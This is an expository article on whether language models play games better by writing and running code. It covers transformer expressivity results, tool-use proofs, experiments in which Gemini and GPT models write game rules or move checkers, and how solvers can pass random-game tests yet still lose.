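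PAL's results did not show whether the benefit came from reasoning in code or from running it. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by testing six models on 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and finding shortest routes. In the first condition, the models reasoned in ordinary language. In the second, they wrote a program and worked out its result in text. In the third, a computer ran the same program.

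| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| Program written, result worked out in text | 17.4% |
| Same program run by a computer | 48.8% |

Writing code made almost no difference unless the code was run. In 33.1% of cases, running the program gave the right answer but the model got it wrong when it worked through the code itself. The reverse happened in only 1.6%. Most of these models were not the leading ones of 2026. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored 54.0% with execution and 42.6% and 41.4% without it, so the stronger model still benefited, though by less. A chess engine executes far more steps than most of these tasks require, so execution should make a larger difference in chess.

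### What a transformer can compute

Computer scientists have also tried to prove what language models can and cannot do. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass the text through the same number of layers to produce each token, however long or hard the problem is.

In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth, built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length. The result assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the network's width would have to grow faster than any power of the input length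 to solve problems outside TC⁰, whereas letting the number of layers grow even logarithmically probably does add power.

TC⁰ circuits can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that this rules out some simple tasks with many dependent steps, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it remains possible that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input length.

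Written reasoning removes the limit on sequential steps, because the model can read each token it writes before producing the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends on how many tokens the model writes. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

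These positive results rely on an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, and a slightly generalised form of the normalisation in ordinary models. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a similar theorem, in which T written steps are enough to simulate a circuit with T gates. It also reports an experiment in which transformers had to work out the result of many successive rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, they were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

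In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, a transformer needs t written tokens to carry out t steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. A language model can therefore carry out alpha-beta search in text, at least in principle, but each step takes a full pass through a network of billions of parameters, while a processor needs only a few instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes "likely intractable in practice".

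A model might be able to write out a search in fewer tokens than the search has steps, since each forward pass does a lot of work in parallel. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove how many tokens, at minimum, a transformer must write to solve several algorithmic problems if its attention picks out only the highest-scoring positions. No such bound is known to cover chess search.

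The theorems also don't establish how well a transformer can play real chess, because they concern problems whose inputs can grow without limit, and a chessboard always has 64 squares. Since chess is finite, a large enough network could in principle store a table of best moves, though no physical network could come close to holding it. The Lc0 network's rating of 2987 without search is a practical reason not to read too much into the limits of a single pass.

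### What calling a program adds

Lin and Xu's *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) gives two proofs that code execution lets a language model do more. The first uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns a random string of m bits for each new question and the same string if the question is repeated. A model that can call the oracle always gets the string, while one that can't has to guess it and succeeds with probability 2^−m, or about one in 10^77 for 256 bits. With the tool, a model therefore has a reasonable chance of producing some correct answers that it would practically never produce without it.

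The proof is valid, but little about chess follows from it. By definition, nobody can calculate a random oracle's output without calling the oracle, whereas a chess engine's output follows from rules that the model knows and could work through in text with enough tokens.

Lin and Xu's second proof deals with that limit. They fix a token budget that covers the prompt, the model's output and everything sent to or returned by the tool, and ask which algorithms a model can carry out within it. A program that loops over ten million cases takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out every case takes tokens in proportion to the number of cases. For any budget, then, some problem is large enough that only the program fits. Under the assumptions in the table, a four-ply alpha-beta search written out as text fits in a budget of a million tokens, but a six-ply search does not. An engine that can run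 either search fits easily.

This argument compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so it does not rule out a different method that needs little text, such as recognising a good move from experience. The comparison is also based on token counts, not running time. A program that searches all 35^12 lines of twelve half-moves is only a few lines long, but at ten million positions a second it would run for more than 10,000 years. Chess programmers need alpha-beta and good move ordering to make the search fast enough to use.

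Both proofs also assume that a model with a tool can still do everything it could do before, because it can choose not to use the tool. Trained models don't always keep those abilities. Lin and Xu gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. It solved 15.4% of the problems only with Python and 1.8% only in text. The version with Python had received further training, and Lin and Xu describe the text version simply as Qwen3-8B, so the tool may not account for the whole gain.

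Some related proofs concern models with a fixed amount of memory, which, unlike transformers, do not keep the whole text available. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* that a tool with a fixed amount of memory adds almost nothing to what such a model can compute, but a single unlimited tape that it can read and write lets it carry out any computation. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained fixed-memory models to add numbers of up to five digits using an external memory, and the models could then add 1,000-digit numbers. The models had to use the tool repeatedly to get this benefit, and the paper proves that a model limited to a single call cannot handle answers that grow without limit.

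### A modern engine on a 1995 processor

If a well-written program needs little computing power to play well, a model with an ordinary computer has a lot to gain from writing one. An earlier experiment, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured how a modern engine's strength falls as it examines fewer positions. The engine was still rated 2802 when it examined about 68,000 positions a move, somewhat fewer than the 86,000 of the ideal six-ply search, and 1903 when it examined 4,300. The formula spreads positions evenly over six half-moves, but the engine follows promising lines much deeper.

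Carlini's Stockfish port also shows how strong a search program can be on slow hardware. It runs on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor released in November 1995, with 64 megabytes of memory. Carlini measured a rating of 3109 at ten seconds a move and 3180 at 30 seconds, and estimates 3300 at the pace of a classical tournament game. Kasparov's rating was just under 2800. Deep Blue used 480 specially built chess chips to examine 200 million positions a second, and Carlini puts its rating at 2700.

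The figure of 3300 is an extrapolation, since one old computer cannot play enough long games to measure it. Tripling the thinking time from 10 to 30 seconds added about 70 points. Carlini assumed roughly the same gain for each further tripling, up to about six minutes a move, and then rounded down. Each tripling between 1 and 10 seconds had added about 125 points, so the gains were already shrinking. Even if thinking for longer than 30 seconds added nothing, the port would be rated almost 400 points above Kasparov, although ratings from engine matches may not carry over exactly to games against humans.

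Carlini also tested Crafty, an engine from 1996. At one second a move, the original program was rated 1999 on a Pentium Pro and 2614 on a modern processor, a gain of 615 points. Adding modern search methods and a neural-network evaluation raised its rating on the Pentium Pro to 2718, a gain of about 720. The two gains are similar in size, so hardware still matters, but better programming can make up for a very large difference in hardware. When the modern engine on the Pentium Pro played 100 games against the 1996 version of Crafty on the modern machine, it won 78, drew 17 and lost 5. By the Elo formula, that is an advantage of about 320 points.

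The port also benefits indirectly from modern hardware, because Stockfish's developers used modern computers to train its evaluation network and test its search. A language model writing an engine from scratch has only what it learned about engine programming in training. Carlini's 3300 therefore indicates how strong a program can be, but it poorly predicts the strength of an engine that a model will write.

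### What the theory leaves open

The case for a search program depends on the model writing a correct one. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, about 70% of the failures in running code came from programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer. Such errors are harder to notice in chess, since an engine with a poor evaluation function still returns a legal move. Theorems about what transformers can express don't give the probability that a particular model will write 2,000 lines of chess code correctly.

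The model also has to decide to write a program. On one competition problem, Lin and Xu's Python-trained model used no code in four of 16 attempts. After they changed the training to reward early use of code, it used code in all 16, and the typical number of calls rose from two to 13. Its accuracy on the whole competition hardly changed, so using a tool more often does not necessarily improve a model's answers.

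The remaining condition is time. The model must write and test the engine before the game begins or on its own clock, and the engine must then choose each move within the time limit. In the table, an eight-ply search with perfect move ordering takes 0.3 seconds in a compiled program and 15 seconds in Python. With one second per move, the model's choice of programming language could determine how far ahead the engine can search.

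## Experiments in which the same model plays and programs

Researchers can test whether writing a solver helps a model by having the model play unaided against code it wrote beforehand. Two Google DeepMind studies did this with Gemini models, and an independent researcher repeated part of one study with OpenAI models. The code usually won, but in several games it won mainly because the unaided model made illegal moves, so the win rates alone don't show how much the code's look-ahead contributed.

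### From five recorded games to a playing program

In the Code World Models experiment, Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games between random players. Each record listed the positions, the legal moves, the moves chosen and the scores. The model had to write Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the position after a move, return the score and detect the end of the game. The functions followed the format of OpenSpiel, a collection of game programs, so that a search algorithm could call them.

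Software turned every recorded move into tests and sent the model an error report when its code crashed or predicted the wrong position or the wrong set of legal moves. The software kept earlier versions of the code and chose which one to revise next partly at random, favouring those that had passed many tests or had rarely been revised. The model could make up to 500 attempts. The researchers then checked the code on 10,000 moves from 100 other games, in which some players moved at random and others used a search algorithm.

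One of the ten games was generalised chess, which the researchers invented so that Gemini could not have learned its rules in training. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a five-by-five board with infantry, cavalry and generals, on which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Gemini needed 5.2 attempts on average to program the rules, and the programs were right on all the test moves.

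During play, the researchers' Monte Carlo tree search used the written rules to run 1,000 simulations before each move. When a simulation reached a new position, the search estimated its value either with ten random playouts, which are games continued from that position with random moves, or with an evaluation function that Gemini had written. The evaluation functions improved results in only two of the ten games tested, so the researchers used them only there. In generalised chess, the search used random playouts, up to 10,000 per move.

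The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro playing unaided. It had the same rules and five records, and it could decide how long to think. The match software did not show either player which moves were legal, and a player that crashed, ran out of time or tried an illegal move forfeited the game. Lehrach and colleagues generated five programs for each game, threw out the bad ones and picked one of the rest at random for each match. They ran 100 matches with the program moving first and 100 with it moving second.

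### Wins in play and wins by forfeit

The next table combines the two sets of 100 matches for the seven games that end in a win, a loss or a draw. In Quadranto and Hand of war, players cannot see the full position.

| Game | Invented for the study | Program's wins | Draws | Program's losses | Wins by Gemini's forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | No | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
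| Tic-tac-toe on a larger board | Yes | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Backgammon | No | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised chess | Yes | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto | Yes | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of war | Yes | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

In generalised chess, the program won all 200 games against Gemini, moving first in 100 and second in 100. Gemini forfeited 92 of the games in which the program moved first and 97 of those in which it moved second, so only 11 games reached a normal end. The program's wins in those 11 suggest that it was also the better player, but 11 games are too few to measure by how much.

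A moderate error rate is enough to produce this many forfeits. If Gemini had to make about 20 moves per game, and each move had an independent 86.5% chance of being legal, it would finish only 5.5% of its games, which matches the observed rate. Gemini could have handled most of the game correctly and still lost almost every match by forfeit.

But legal moves alone are not enough to beat the program. Lehrach and colleagues also matched it against a player that chose legal moves at random, and the program won all 200 games of generalised chess. The search must therefore have found good moves as well as legal ones. It is not known how Gemini would have done with a list of legal moves, or with a second attempt after an illegal one.

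Connect Four is better evidence that look-ahead helps, because 197 of the program's 200 wins came in games that Gemini played to the end. The program also won clearly at the larger version of tic-tac-toe without any forfeits, although there it had help from an evaluation function. Backgammon provides no evidence about strategy, since Gemini forfeited every game.

### What the written rules contributed

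Lehrach and colleagues pitted a search that used Gemini's version of each game's rules against the same search using the correct rules. In generalised chess, Gemini's version won 67 games, lost 60 and drew 73. In Connect Four, it won 97 and lost 103. These results are close to even, as expected if Gemini had copied the rules correctly. They also mean that the program's skill in generalised chess came from a search algorithm that people supplied. Gemini contributed the code for the rules, which it wrote from a page of rules and five game records.

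Gemini's version won 125 games and lost 75 on the larger tic-tac-toe board. Its opponent had the correct rules but no evaluation function, so this was one of the few cases in which the model's own evaluation of positions made the search stronger.

In backgammon, by contrast, the search with Gemini's rules won only 15 of 200 games against the search with the correct rules and lost the other 185. This contradicts Lehrach and colleagues' statement that neither side clearly wins in any of the fully visible games. Gemini's code was right on 99.93% of the test moves, so either the few remaining errors matter a great deal in play or the two programs differ in some way that the tests did not detect. The program still beat unaided Gemini 200 to 0, so a weak program can have a perfect record against a model that forfeits.

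The written rules are also useful without tree search. In another test, the researchers trained a small neural network by having it play ten million moves inside Gemini's code. The network then chose moves without looking ahead. It beat unaided Gemini at generalised chess but lost to the tree search that used the same rules.

### Games with hidden cards

When players cannot see each other's cards, a program must also guess what is hidden. Lehrach and colleagues therefore had Gemini write a function that takes what one player has seen and returns a sequence of moves and deals that could have led to it. The search runs its simulations from many such guesses. In the main version of the experiment, the five game records included the hidden information, but the matches were played with it hidden as usual.

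Hand of war was the only one of the ten games in which unaided Gemini won more often than the program. Fifty of the program's 118 losses were forfeits. The program also did badly against the random player, winning 66 games and losing 119, so its poor record against Gemini does not show that Gemini was especially good at the game. The researchers tried two other ways of learning the game, and both worked better.

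| How Gemini learned to guess hidden information | Wins against unaided Gemini | Draws | Losses | Losses by program's forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records, guess the past moves and deals | 68 | 14 | 118 | 50 |
| Full records, guess the current position directly | 85 | 26 | 89 | 0 |
| Records of one player's view only, guess the past moves and deals | 95 | 38 | 67 | 0 |

The program did best when Gemini had the least information to learn from. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that without the full records, Gemini could describe the game more simply. Both alternative versions beat the random player by more than two to one, so a faulty guessing function is a more likely cause of the original defeat than Hand of war being unsuitable for search.

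Gin rummy was harder, and after all 500 attempts Gemini's best code passed only about 78% of the tests on the recorded games and 75% on new ones. The researchers blame the scoring, which takes several stages. A player ends the hand by knocking, the opponent may add cards to the knocker's combinations, and the players then count their unmatched cards and check whether the knocker has been undercut. Gemini had only five games from which to correct mistakes in all of these rules.

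By the study's measure, the program nevertheless beat unaided Gemini at gin rummy, with an average score of more than 120 points a game, but only because Gemini was even worse at completing a game. Gemini forfeited 99% of the games when the program moved first and all of them when it moved second. The averages are what a 123-point penalty for each forfeit would produce if neither player gained or lost points in the remaining games. The same calculation fits the program's results against the other opponents. The program forfeited 94% of its games against a search with the correct rules, and it finished slightly behind the random player.

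The two remaining games produced better evidence. In a bargaining game, the program averaged 8.9 points to Gemini's 3.3 when it went first and 8.8 to 4.7 when it went second, with almost no forfeits. In Leduc poker, a small version of the game, the program lost 0.03 chips a game from one seat and won 1.55 from the other. Lehrach and colleagues note that the poker results varied widely.

They report that the program beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. Of those nine, standard tic-tac-toe was nearly always a draw, the poker result is uncertain, and forfeits decided backgammon, gin rummy and almost all of generalised chess. The program clearly played better in only the other four: Connect Four, the larger tic-tac-toe board, Quadranto and bargaining. That is still a good result for code that Gemini wrote from a description and five random games.

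### A Connect Four match without illegal moves

Aguilar Martín repeated the experiment on Connect Four and tic-tac-toe with two smaller OpenAI models. Each model wrote the rules of each game as code, and a tree search used that code to choose moves against the same model playing unaided. Each pairing played 30 games.

| Game | Model | Program's wins | Draws | Program's losses | Unaided model's illegal moves |
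|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Connect Four | GPT-5-nano | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | GPT-5-nano | 21 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

The 29 to 1 result with GPT-5.4-mini is especially informative because the unaided model made no illegal moves, so the program must have won by playing better moves. With 30 games, the 95% confidence interval for the program's win rate runs from about 83% to 99%. Even at 83%, the Elo formula gives the program an advantage of roughly 280 points.

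Both models wrote correct rules for both games on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín thinks they almost certainly recalled the rules from training rather than inferring them from the recorded games. This makes the match a poor test of learning a new game but a reasonable stand-in for chess, which every large model also knows from training. The two Connect Four experiments cost less than 14 cents each in model use, and most of that paid for the unaided player's moves, because the program ran without a model once it was written.

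A model that can write Connect Four may not be able to write other games. GPT-5-nano failed in all five attempts to write the rules of the five-by-five chess game, while GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in four of five. The rest of Aguilar Martín's paper concerns programs that pass such tests but still lose.

### Correcting only the illegal moves

Since so many of these wins came from forfeits, a natural comparison is a model that chooses its own moves but has code to stop illegal ones. Lou and colleagues tested this in AutoHarness, a study by several of the same researchers that grew out of Gemini 2.5 Flash's illegal moves in Kaggle's chess competition. Carter Wendelken, who worked on both studies, says in a talk transcript, Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), that the team wanted the simplest correction that would make the model play better. A full set of rules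 had proved hard to write for complex games, and tree search can be slow.

The researchers used 145 one-player and two-player games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games. They left out games based on free conversation. They also removed any list of available moves from the text so that the code could not copy it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two functions for each game, one to propose a legal move and one to judge whether a given move was legal. The code then played in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 moves, stopping at the first illegal move or crash. Each round of revision used up to five failures. Once the code proposed only legal moves, the researchers tested it on 10,000 further moves in each game, and every move was legal in all 145 games.

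*Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash made legal chess moves 83.98% of the time on its own, while the finished chess code made legal moves 100% of the time. The code could find the king and check whether an enemy piece attacked a given square, which a chess engine's move generator also needs to do.

Luck in the early drafts evidently has a large effect on how many rounds of revision the model needs to get a game's rules right, so the 64 rounds that chess took are not a reliable measure of its difficulty. Two other versions of chess in the collection took 16 and 19 rounds. The board game Breakthrough took two rounds in its standard version and 136 on a smaller board.

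Lou and colleagues ran 40 matches in each of 16 two-player games, including chess. The model with the checker won 64.8% of matches against Gemini 2.5 Flash without it, and came out ahead in 12 of the 16 games. It won 56.3% and lost 38.2% against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, also without a checker, and came out ahead in nine games. A cheap model with a small program it had written itself could therefore beat a more expensive model from the same family.

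The choice of games favoured the checker. Wendelken explains that the researchers considered only games in which Gemini 2.5 Flash made legal moves less than 99% of the time, and all 16 appear in Murphy's list of such games. In a game where the model already made only legal moves, a checker would have had nothing to correct. The result shows how much a model can lose through illegal moves, and that the model can write the code to prevent them. It does not show that the smaller model had the better strategy, because the larger one played without a checker.

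### Replacing the player with a program

For 16 one-player games, Lou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that chose every move. The model now received the game's score as well as reports of illegal moves, and it could revise each program up to 256 times. It used 89.4 rounds on average. The finished programs ran without a language model.

This part of the study lets readers compare the same model playing unaided, playing with a checker, and replaced by a program it wrote. The next table gives average scores for all 16 games and for six of them, with 1 as the best possible score. For comparison, it includes GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort without any written code.

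| Game | Gemini 2.5 Flash unaided | With its checker | Program it wrote | GPT-5.2, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 games | 0.673 | 0.745 | 0.870 | 0.844 |
| Peg-jumping puzzle | 0.325 | 0.782 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen puzzle | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.215 | 0.308 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Minesweeper | 0.637 | 0.686 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 | 0.410 | 0.480 |
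| Bandit | 0.398 | 0.208 | 0.459 | 1.000 |

How much the checker helps depends on the game. In the peg-jumping puzzle, only 68% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's own moves were legal, and the checker alone produced about two-thirds of the total improvement. In the fifteen puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, and in 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles, the checker produced less than 15% of the improvement. Most of the improvement in those two games came from letting a program choose the moves. Across all 16 games, the checker accounted for a little more than a third of the difference between the model's unaided play and the program's play.

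Even with the checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash made illegal moves 3.4% of the time in the fifteen puzzle and 2.8% in Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving blocked cars. The perfect scores in the earlier test came from moves that the code itself had generated. A language model may generate stranger moves that the checker wrongly accepts, or it may keep generating illegal ones until it runs out of attempts.

The Minesweeper program that Gemini wrote opens near the centre of the board, then uses the revealed numbers to find squares that must be safe or must contain mines. It compares overlapping groups of squares to deduce more. If no square is certainly safe, it estimates the risk of each one and picks the least risky. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.637 when it had to make such deductions in text and 0.940 when a computer carried them out.

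The programs' narrow lead over GPT-5.2 at high effort, 0.870 to 0.844, is less impressive than their gain over Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored higher than GPT-5.2 in only three games, lower in five, and the same in eight. Large wins in the peg-jumping and fifteen puzzles outweighed a heavy loss in Bandit, in which a player must find by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. Because of the cost, the researchers also ran GPT-5.2 at high effort only five times per game, compared with 20 times for the programs. Murphy adds that the newer Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.833. On average, the programs were about level with much stronger models. They cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests, with and without high effort, cost about $640.

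The comparison is not quite even, because Gemini 2.5 Flash saw how earlier versions of its programs had scored and could revise them dozens of times, whereas the unaided models started each game without such experience. Some of the programs' advantage may come from this feedback rather than from the use of code. A fairer test would let the unaided model play as many practice games as the programs did and write notes to use in later games.

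### Why the two-player games had no complete programs

Lou and colleagues did not try to write complete programs for two-player games such as chess. They explain that a player in these games has to reason about what the opponent will do, which often requires something like tree search during the game. Their method could in principle produce such a program, but the model would also have to write the full rules for the search to use, which they consider difficult for games presented as text. Murphy similarly notes that fixed strategies struggle against opponents whose behaviour changes.

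Their earlier study gives some support to this reasoning. According to Wendelken, the team also had the model write a strategy directly, which worked but was generally weaker than combining written rules with tree search. A Minesweeper program can do well with a few fixed methods of deduction, but a chess program that cannot look ahead will miss simple replies.

The difficulty comes partly from the method. In AutoHarness, the model revises a pair of functions that read a text board, using a few error reports at a time. A coding agent has far more freedom, and Acher and Jézéquel's agents wrote complete chess engines, including the search. The decision to leave out two-player programs is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can write one.

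### What people decided in advance

In each of these experiments, researchers decided that the model should program and what its functions should do. They supplied the recorded games or the practice environment, ran the tests and returned the errors. In the Code World Models experiment, they also supplied the tree search and chose its number of simulations. The unaided players had no access to code. The experiments therefore show what happens when researchers arrange for a model to program, but not whether a model would think to program when someone asks it for a move.

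Testing and revision may have helped less than it seems in some of these experiments. The models in the Connect Four replication needed no corrections, and Gemini needed only a few for generalised chess. Revision mattered much more in Hand of war, where Gemini needed 144 attempts on average. The choice of search algorithm was probably more important, because search provided all of the program's look-ahead. Tree search is standard in textbooks on game programming, and a model may well be able to write it, but these experiments did not ask Gemini to.

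These experiments did not test a written search on ordinary chess. Generalised chess has a much smaller board, and Aguilar Martín found that random games of it last 32 half-moves on average and rarely reach the limit of 100. Most random games therefore end with one side capturing the general, which gives the search a useful signal. In ordinary chess, random players seldom give checkmate and most of their games are draws, so a search based on random games would get a much weaker signal. To play ordinary chess by this method, a model would need a good evaluation function, and the ones Gemini wrote improved its play in only two of the ten games.

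The models are also old for late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost many games through illegal moves, while the leading models on the Lichess Classical list now make almost none in ordinary chess. Against these newer models, a program would gain far less from preventing illegal moves. It could still gain from look-ahead, as one did in Connect Four against GPT-5.4-mini, which followed the rules in all 30 games but won only one.

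## How a written solver can pass its tests and still lose

Lehrach and colleagues tested each program that encoded a game's rules against recorded random games. Their backgammon program was almost perfect on test moves, but a player using it lost heavily to one using the correct rules, and the cause is unclear. Aguilar Martín deliberately left out one rule to create a similar case with a known cause.

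Random games are an easy source of tests, but a search algorithm chooses moves to win, which leads to positions that random play seldom reaches. A program that is wrong only in those positions can pass every test drawn from random games and still lose.

### A rule that random games seldom need

Aguilar Martín first looked for this failure in small games with complete written rules and found none. In tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect play in the one program examined, which had passed its tests. Adding unusual rules to Connect Four did not produce the failure either, because every rule that mattered much to a strong player also came up often in random games.

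The five-by-five chess game was more promising. When a tree search plays both sides, 43% of games reach the limit of 100 half-moves, compared with 3% of random games. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the side with more pieces if both generals survive to the limit. It decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Aguilar Martín says it decides about half of tree-search games. That looks too high, because the tiebreak can decide only games that reach the limit, and in a later count only 27.5% of 120 tree-search games did. That is still several times the rate for random games.

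A program without the tiebreak has 100% transition accuracy on any set of random games that the tiebreak does not decide. It is also at least 98% accurate on the positions its own search visits, since few of them are at the limit with unequal pieces. But over 2,400 games against the same search with the full rules, it scored 0.404, counting a draw as half a point. When both sides had the full rules, the score was 0.495, so the missing rule lowered the score by 0.091 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117). By the Elo formula, a score of 0.404 corresponds to a disadvantage of about 68 points.

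Aguilar Martín wrote that program by hand so that the two sides would differ only in the tiebreak. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules, and nine passed the test. The samples for those nine included no games decided by the tiebreak. All ten programs whose samples included such a game failed. The nine that passed scored 0.345, which is worse than the missing rule alone would explain, so they probably had other faults. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

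### How much harm the test lets through

Suppose a random game triggers the missing rule with probability r. It fails to trigger the rule with probability 1 − r, so N independent games all fail to do so with probability (1 − r)^N. In that case the faulty program passes, and its user pays the play cost. The expected harm is therefore

harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

With a play cost of 0.091 and r = 0.025, the formula gives these values:

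| Random test games (N) | Chance that none triggers the rule | Expected harm, in points per game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.603 | 0.055 |
| 40 | 0.363 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

The harm is an average over cases where the test catches the fault and cases where it doesn't. A faulty program that passes still loses the full 0.091 points per game, however many test games it has passed. Reducing the chance of missing this rule to below 1% takes 182 random games, and about 1,840 for a rule ten times rarer.

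The factor (1 − r)^N is proved, provided the test games are random and independent. Retesting revised code on the same games does not increase N. r is estimated from the 3,000 random games, while the play cost is measured directly. Aguilar Martín found play costs of 0.117 to 0.131 in smaller runs and used 0.12 to tabulate the harm, so the paper's harm figures are about a third higher than those above.

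The expected score a program loses per game because of a fault has a proved upper limit, which is the probability that the search consults the faulty part of the program at least once in the game. Until then, the faulty and correct programs return the same answers, so their games are identical if both use the same random numbers. After that, their scores for the game can differ by at most one point.

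The formula also assumes that the play cost stays the same as r changes. Aguilar Martín tested this indirectly by varying the move limit. As the limit rose from 30 to 100 half-moves, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of competent games that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%. This supports the assumption for this game, but in another game a rule that is rare in random play might also be rare in competent play.

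Testing the finished program on new games makes an omitted rule less likely to go unnoticed. Aguilar Martín (2026) proves in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* that the two exponents then add. If a model sees 40 games while writing its program and the program is then tested on 60 new ones, the chance that the rule appears in none of the 100 is (1 − r)^100, or 8% in this example.

### Why more examples did not help

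If no game in the sample triggers a rule, programs with and without that rule give the same results on every test. The model then cannot learn the rule from the games and has to get it from the written rules or from what it already knows. A larger sample should help because it is more likely to include a game that triggers the rule.

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the models did not infer the tiebreak even when examples were available. GPT-5.4-mini and a larger GPT-5.4 model received the incomplete rules and 40, 120 or 200 games, with new games at each revision. None of the 120 finished programs included the tiebreak. A first batch of 200 games had only a 0.6% chance of containing no example of it.

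The lack of expected results in the error messages could have caused the failure. To test this, Aguilar Martín ran 12 more attempts with messages that included the correct score next to the program's score. None of the 12 programs included the tiebreak, so the missing results do not explain the failure. In nine of the attempts, the model fixed everything else and stalled at an accuracy of about 99.9%. When the written rules included the tiebreak, the model programmed it correctly on the first attempt, so the difficulty was not in writing the code.

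The models may have given more weight to the written rules than to the recorded games. In one of two trials, Claude Sonnet identified the conflicting results but concluded that its draw at the move limit "already matched the specification". A prompt warning that the rules might be incomplete could change the outcome.

Models can sometimes infer a missing rule. In the follow-up paper, Aguilar Martín had GPT-5 models write simulations of a cart that hits a wall and a pendulum that hits a stop, without telling them about either barrier. When the recorded movements included a collision, the models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 programs. They failed in all 156 programs where the missing rule covered a two-dimensional region, such as a disc that stops anything entering it. A single threshold seems much easier to infer than a rule with several conditions, such as the tiebreak, which depends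 on the move limit, whether both generals survive, and the piece count.

### Beacon and the value of one competent game

Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon to make the gap between random and competent play as wide as possible. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and makes eight moves, each 0 or 1. The safe moves are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for type 0, and 1, 0, 1, 0 for type 1. An unsafe move loses immediately. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, and a player wins if only their guess is right.

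A player who knows the rules always survives and can work out the opponent's type from a single move. Two such players therefore always guess each other's type correctly and draw. Two random players both survive only once in 65,536 games.

Aguilar Martín wrote a program that infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round, then reverses that inference. The test found no errors in 8,156 comparisons across 2,000 random games, but the program lost all 1,200 matches against a correct one. In Beacon, both factors in the formula are known exactly. The harm in play is 0.5, because the fault turns a guaranteed draw into a guaranteed loss, and the probability that the random test misses the fault is 0.97. Multiplying them gives an expected harm of 0.485.

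Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a tree search. The search used only the correct rules, so the faulty program could not influence which positions the test covered. The test now found four errors in 8,190 comparisons and rejected the program.

One game was enough because every competent game of Beacon reaches the final round. Testing the tiebreak would take more games. Seven would bring the chance of missing it below 1% if it decides half of competent games, and 17 would if it decides a quarter. Random play would need 182 games for the same assurance. The method requires a correct version of the game and a competent player. Chess programmers have both, since they can take test positions from Stockfish's games or records of human play.

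These results come from one author working on small games. Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak after searching for a rule that would produce the failure, and wrote Beacon's faulty program by hand. The experiments show that the failure is possible and how it arises, but not how common it is in programs that models write for ordinary games.

### Rules that chess tests can miss

In ordinary chess, too, random games differ greatly from competent ones. For *Statistics on random chess games*, Labelle simulated 29 billion games of random moves. About 66% ended because too few pieces remained for checkmate, and only 15% ended in checkmate. In an engine league described in *Season 28 entrance league statistics* (2025), 45% of games ended in checkmate.

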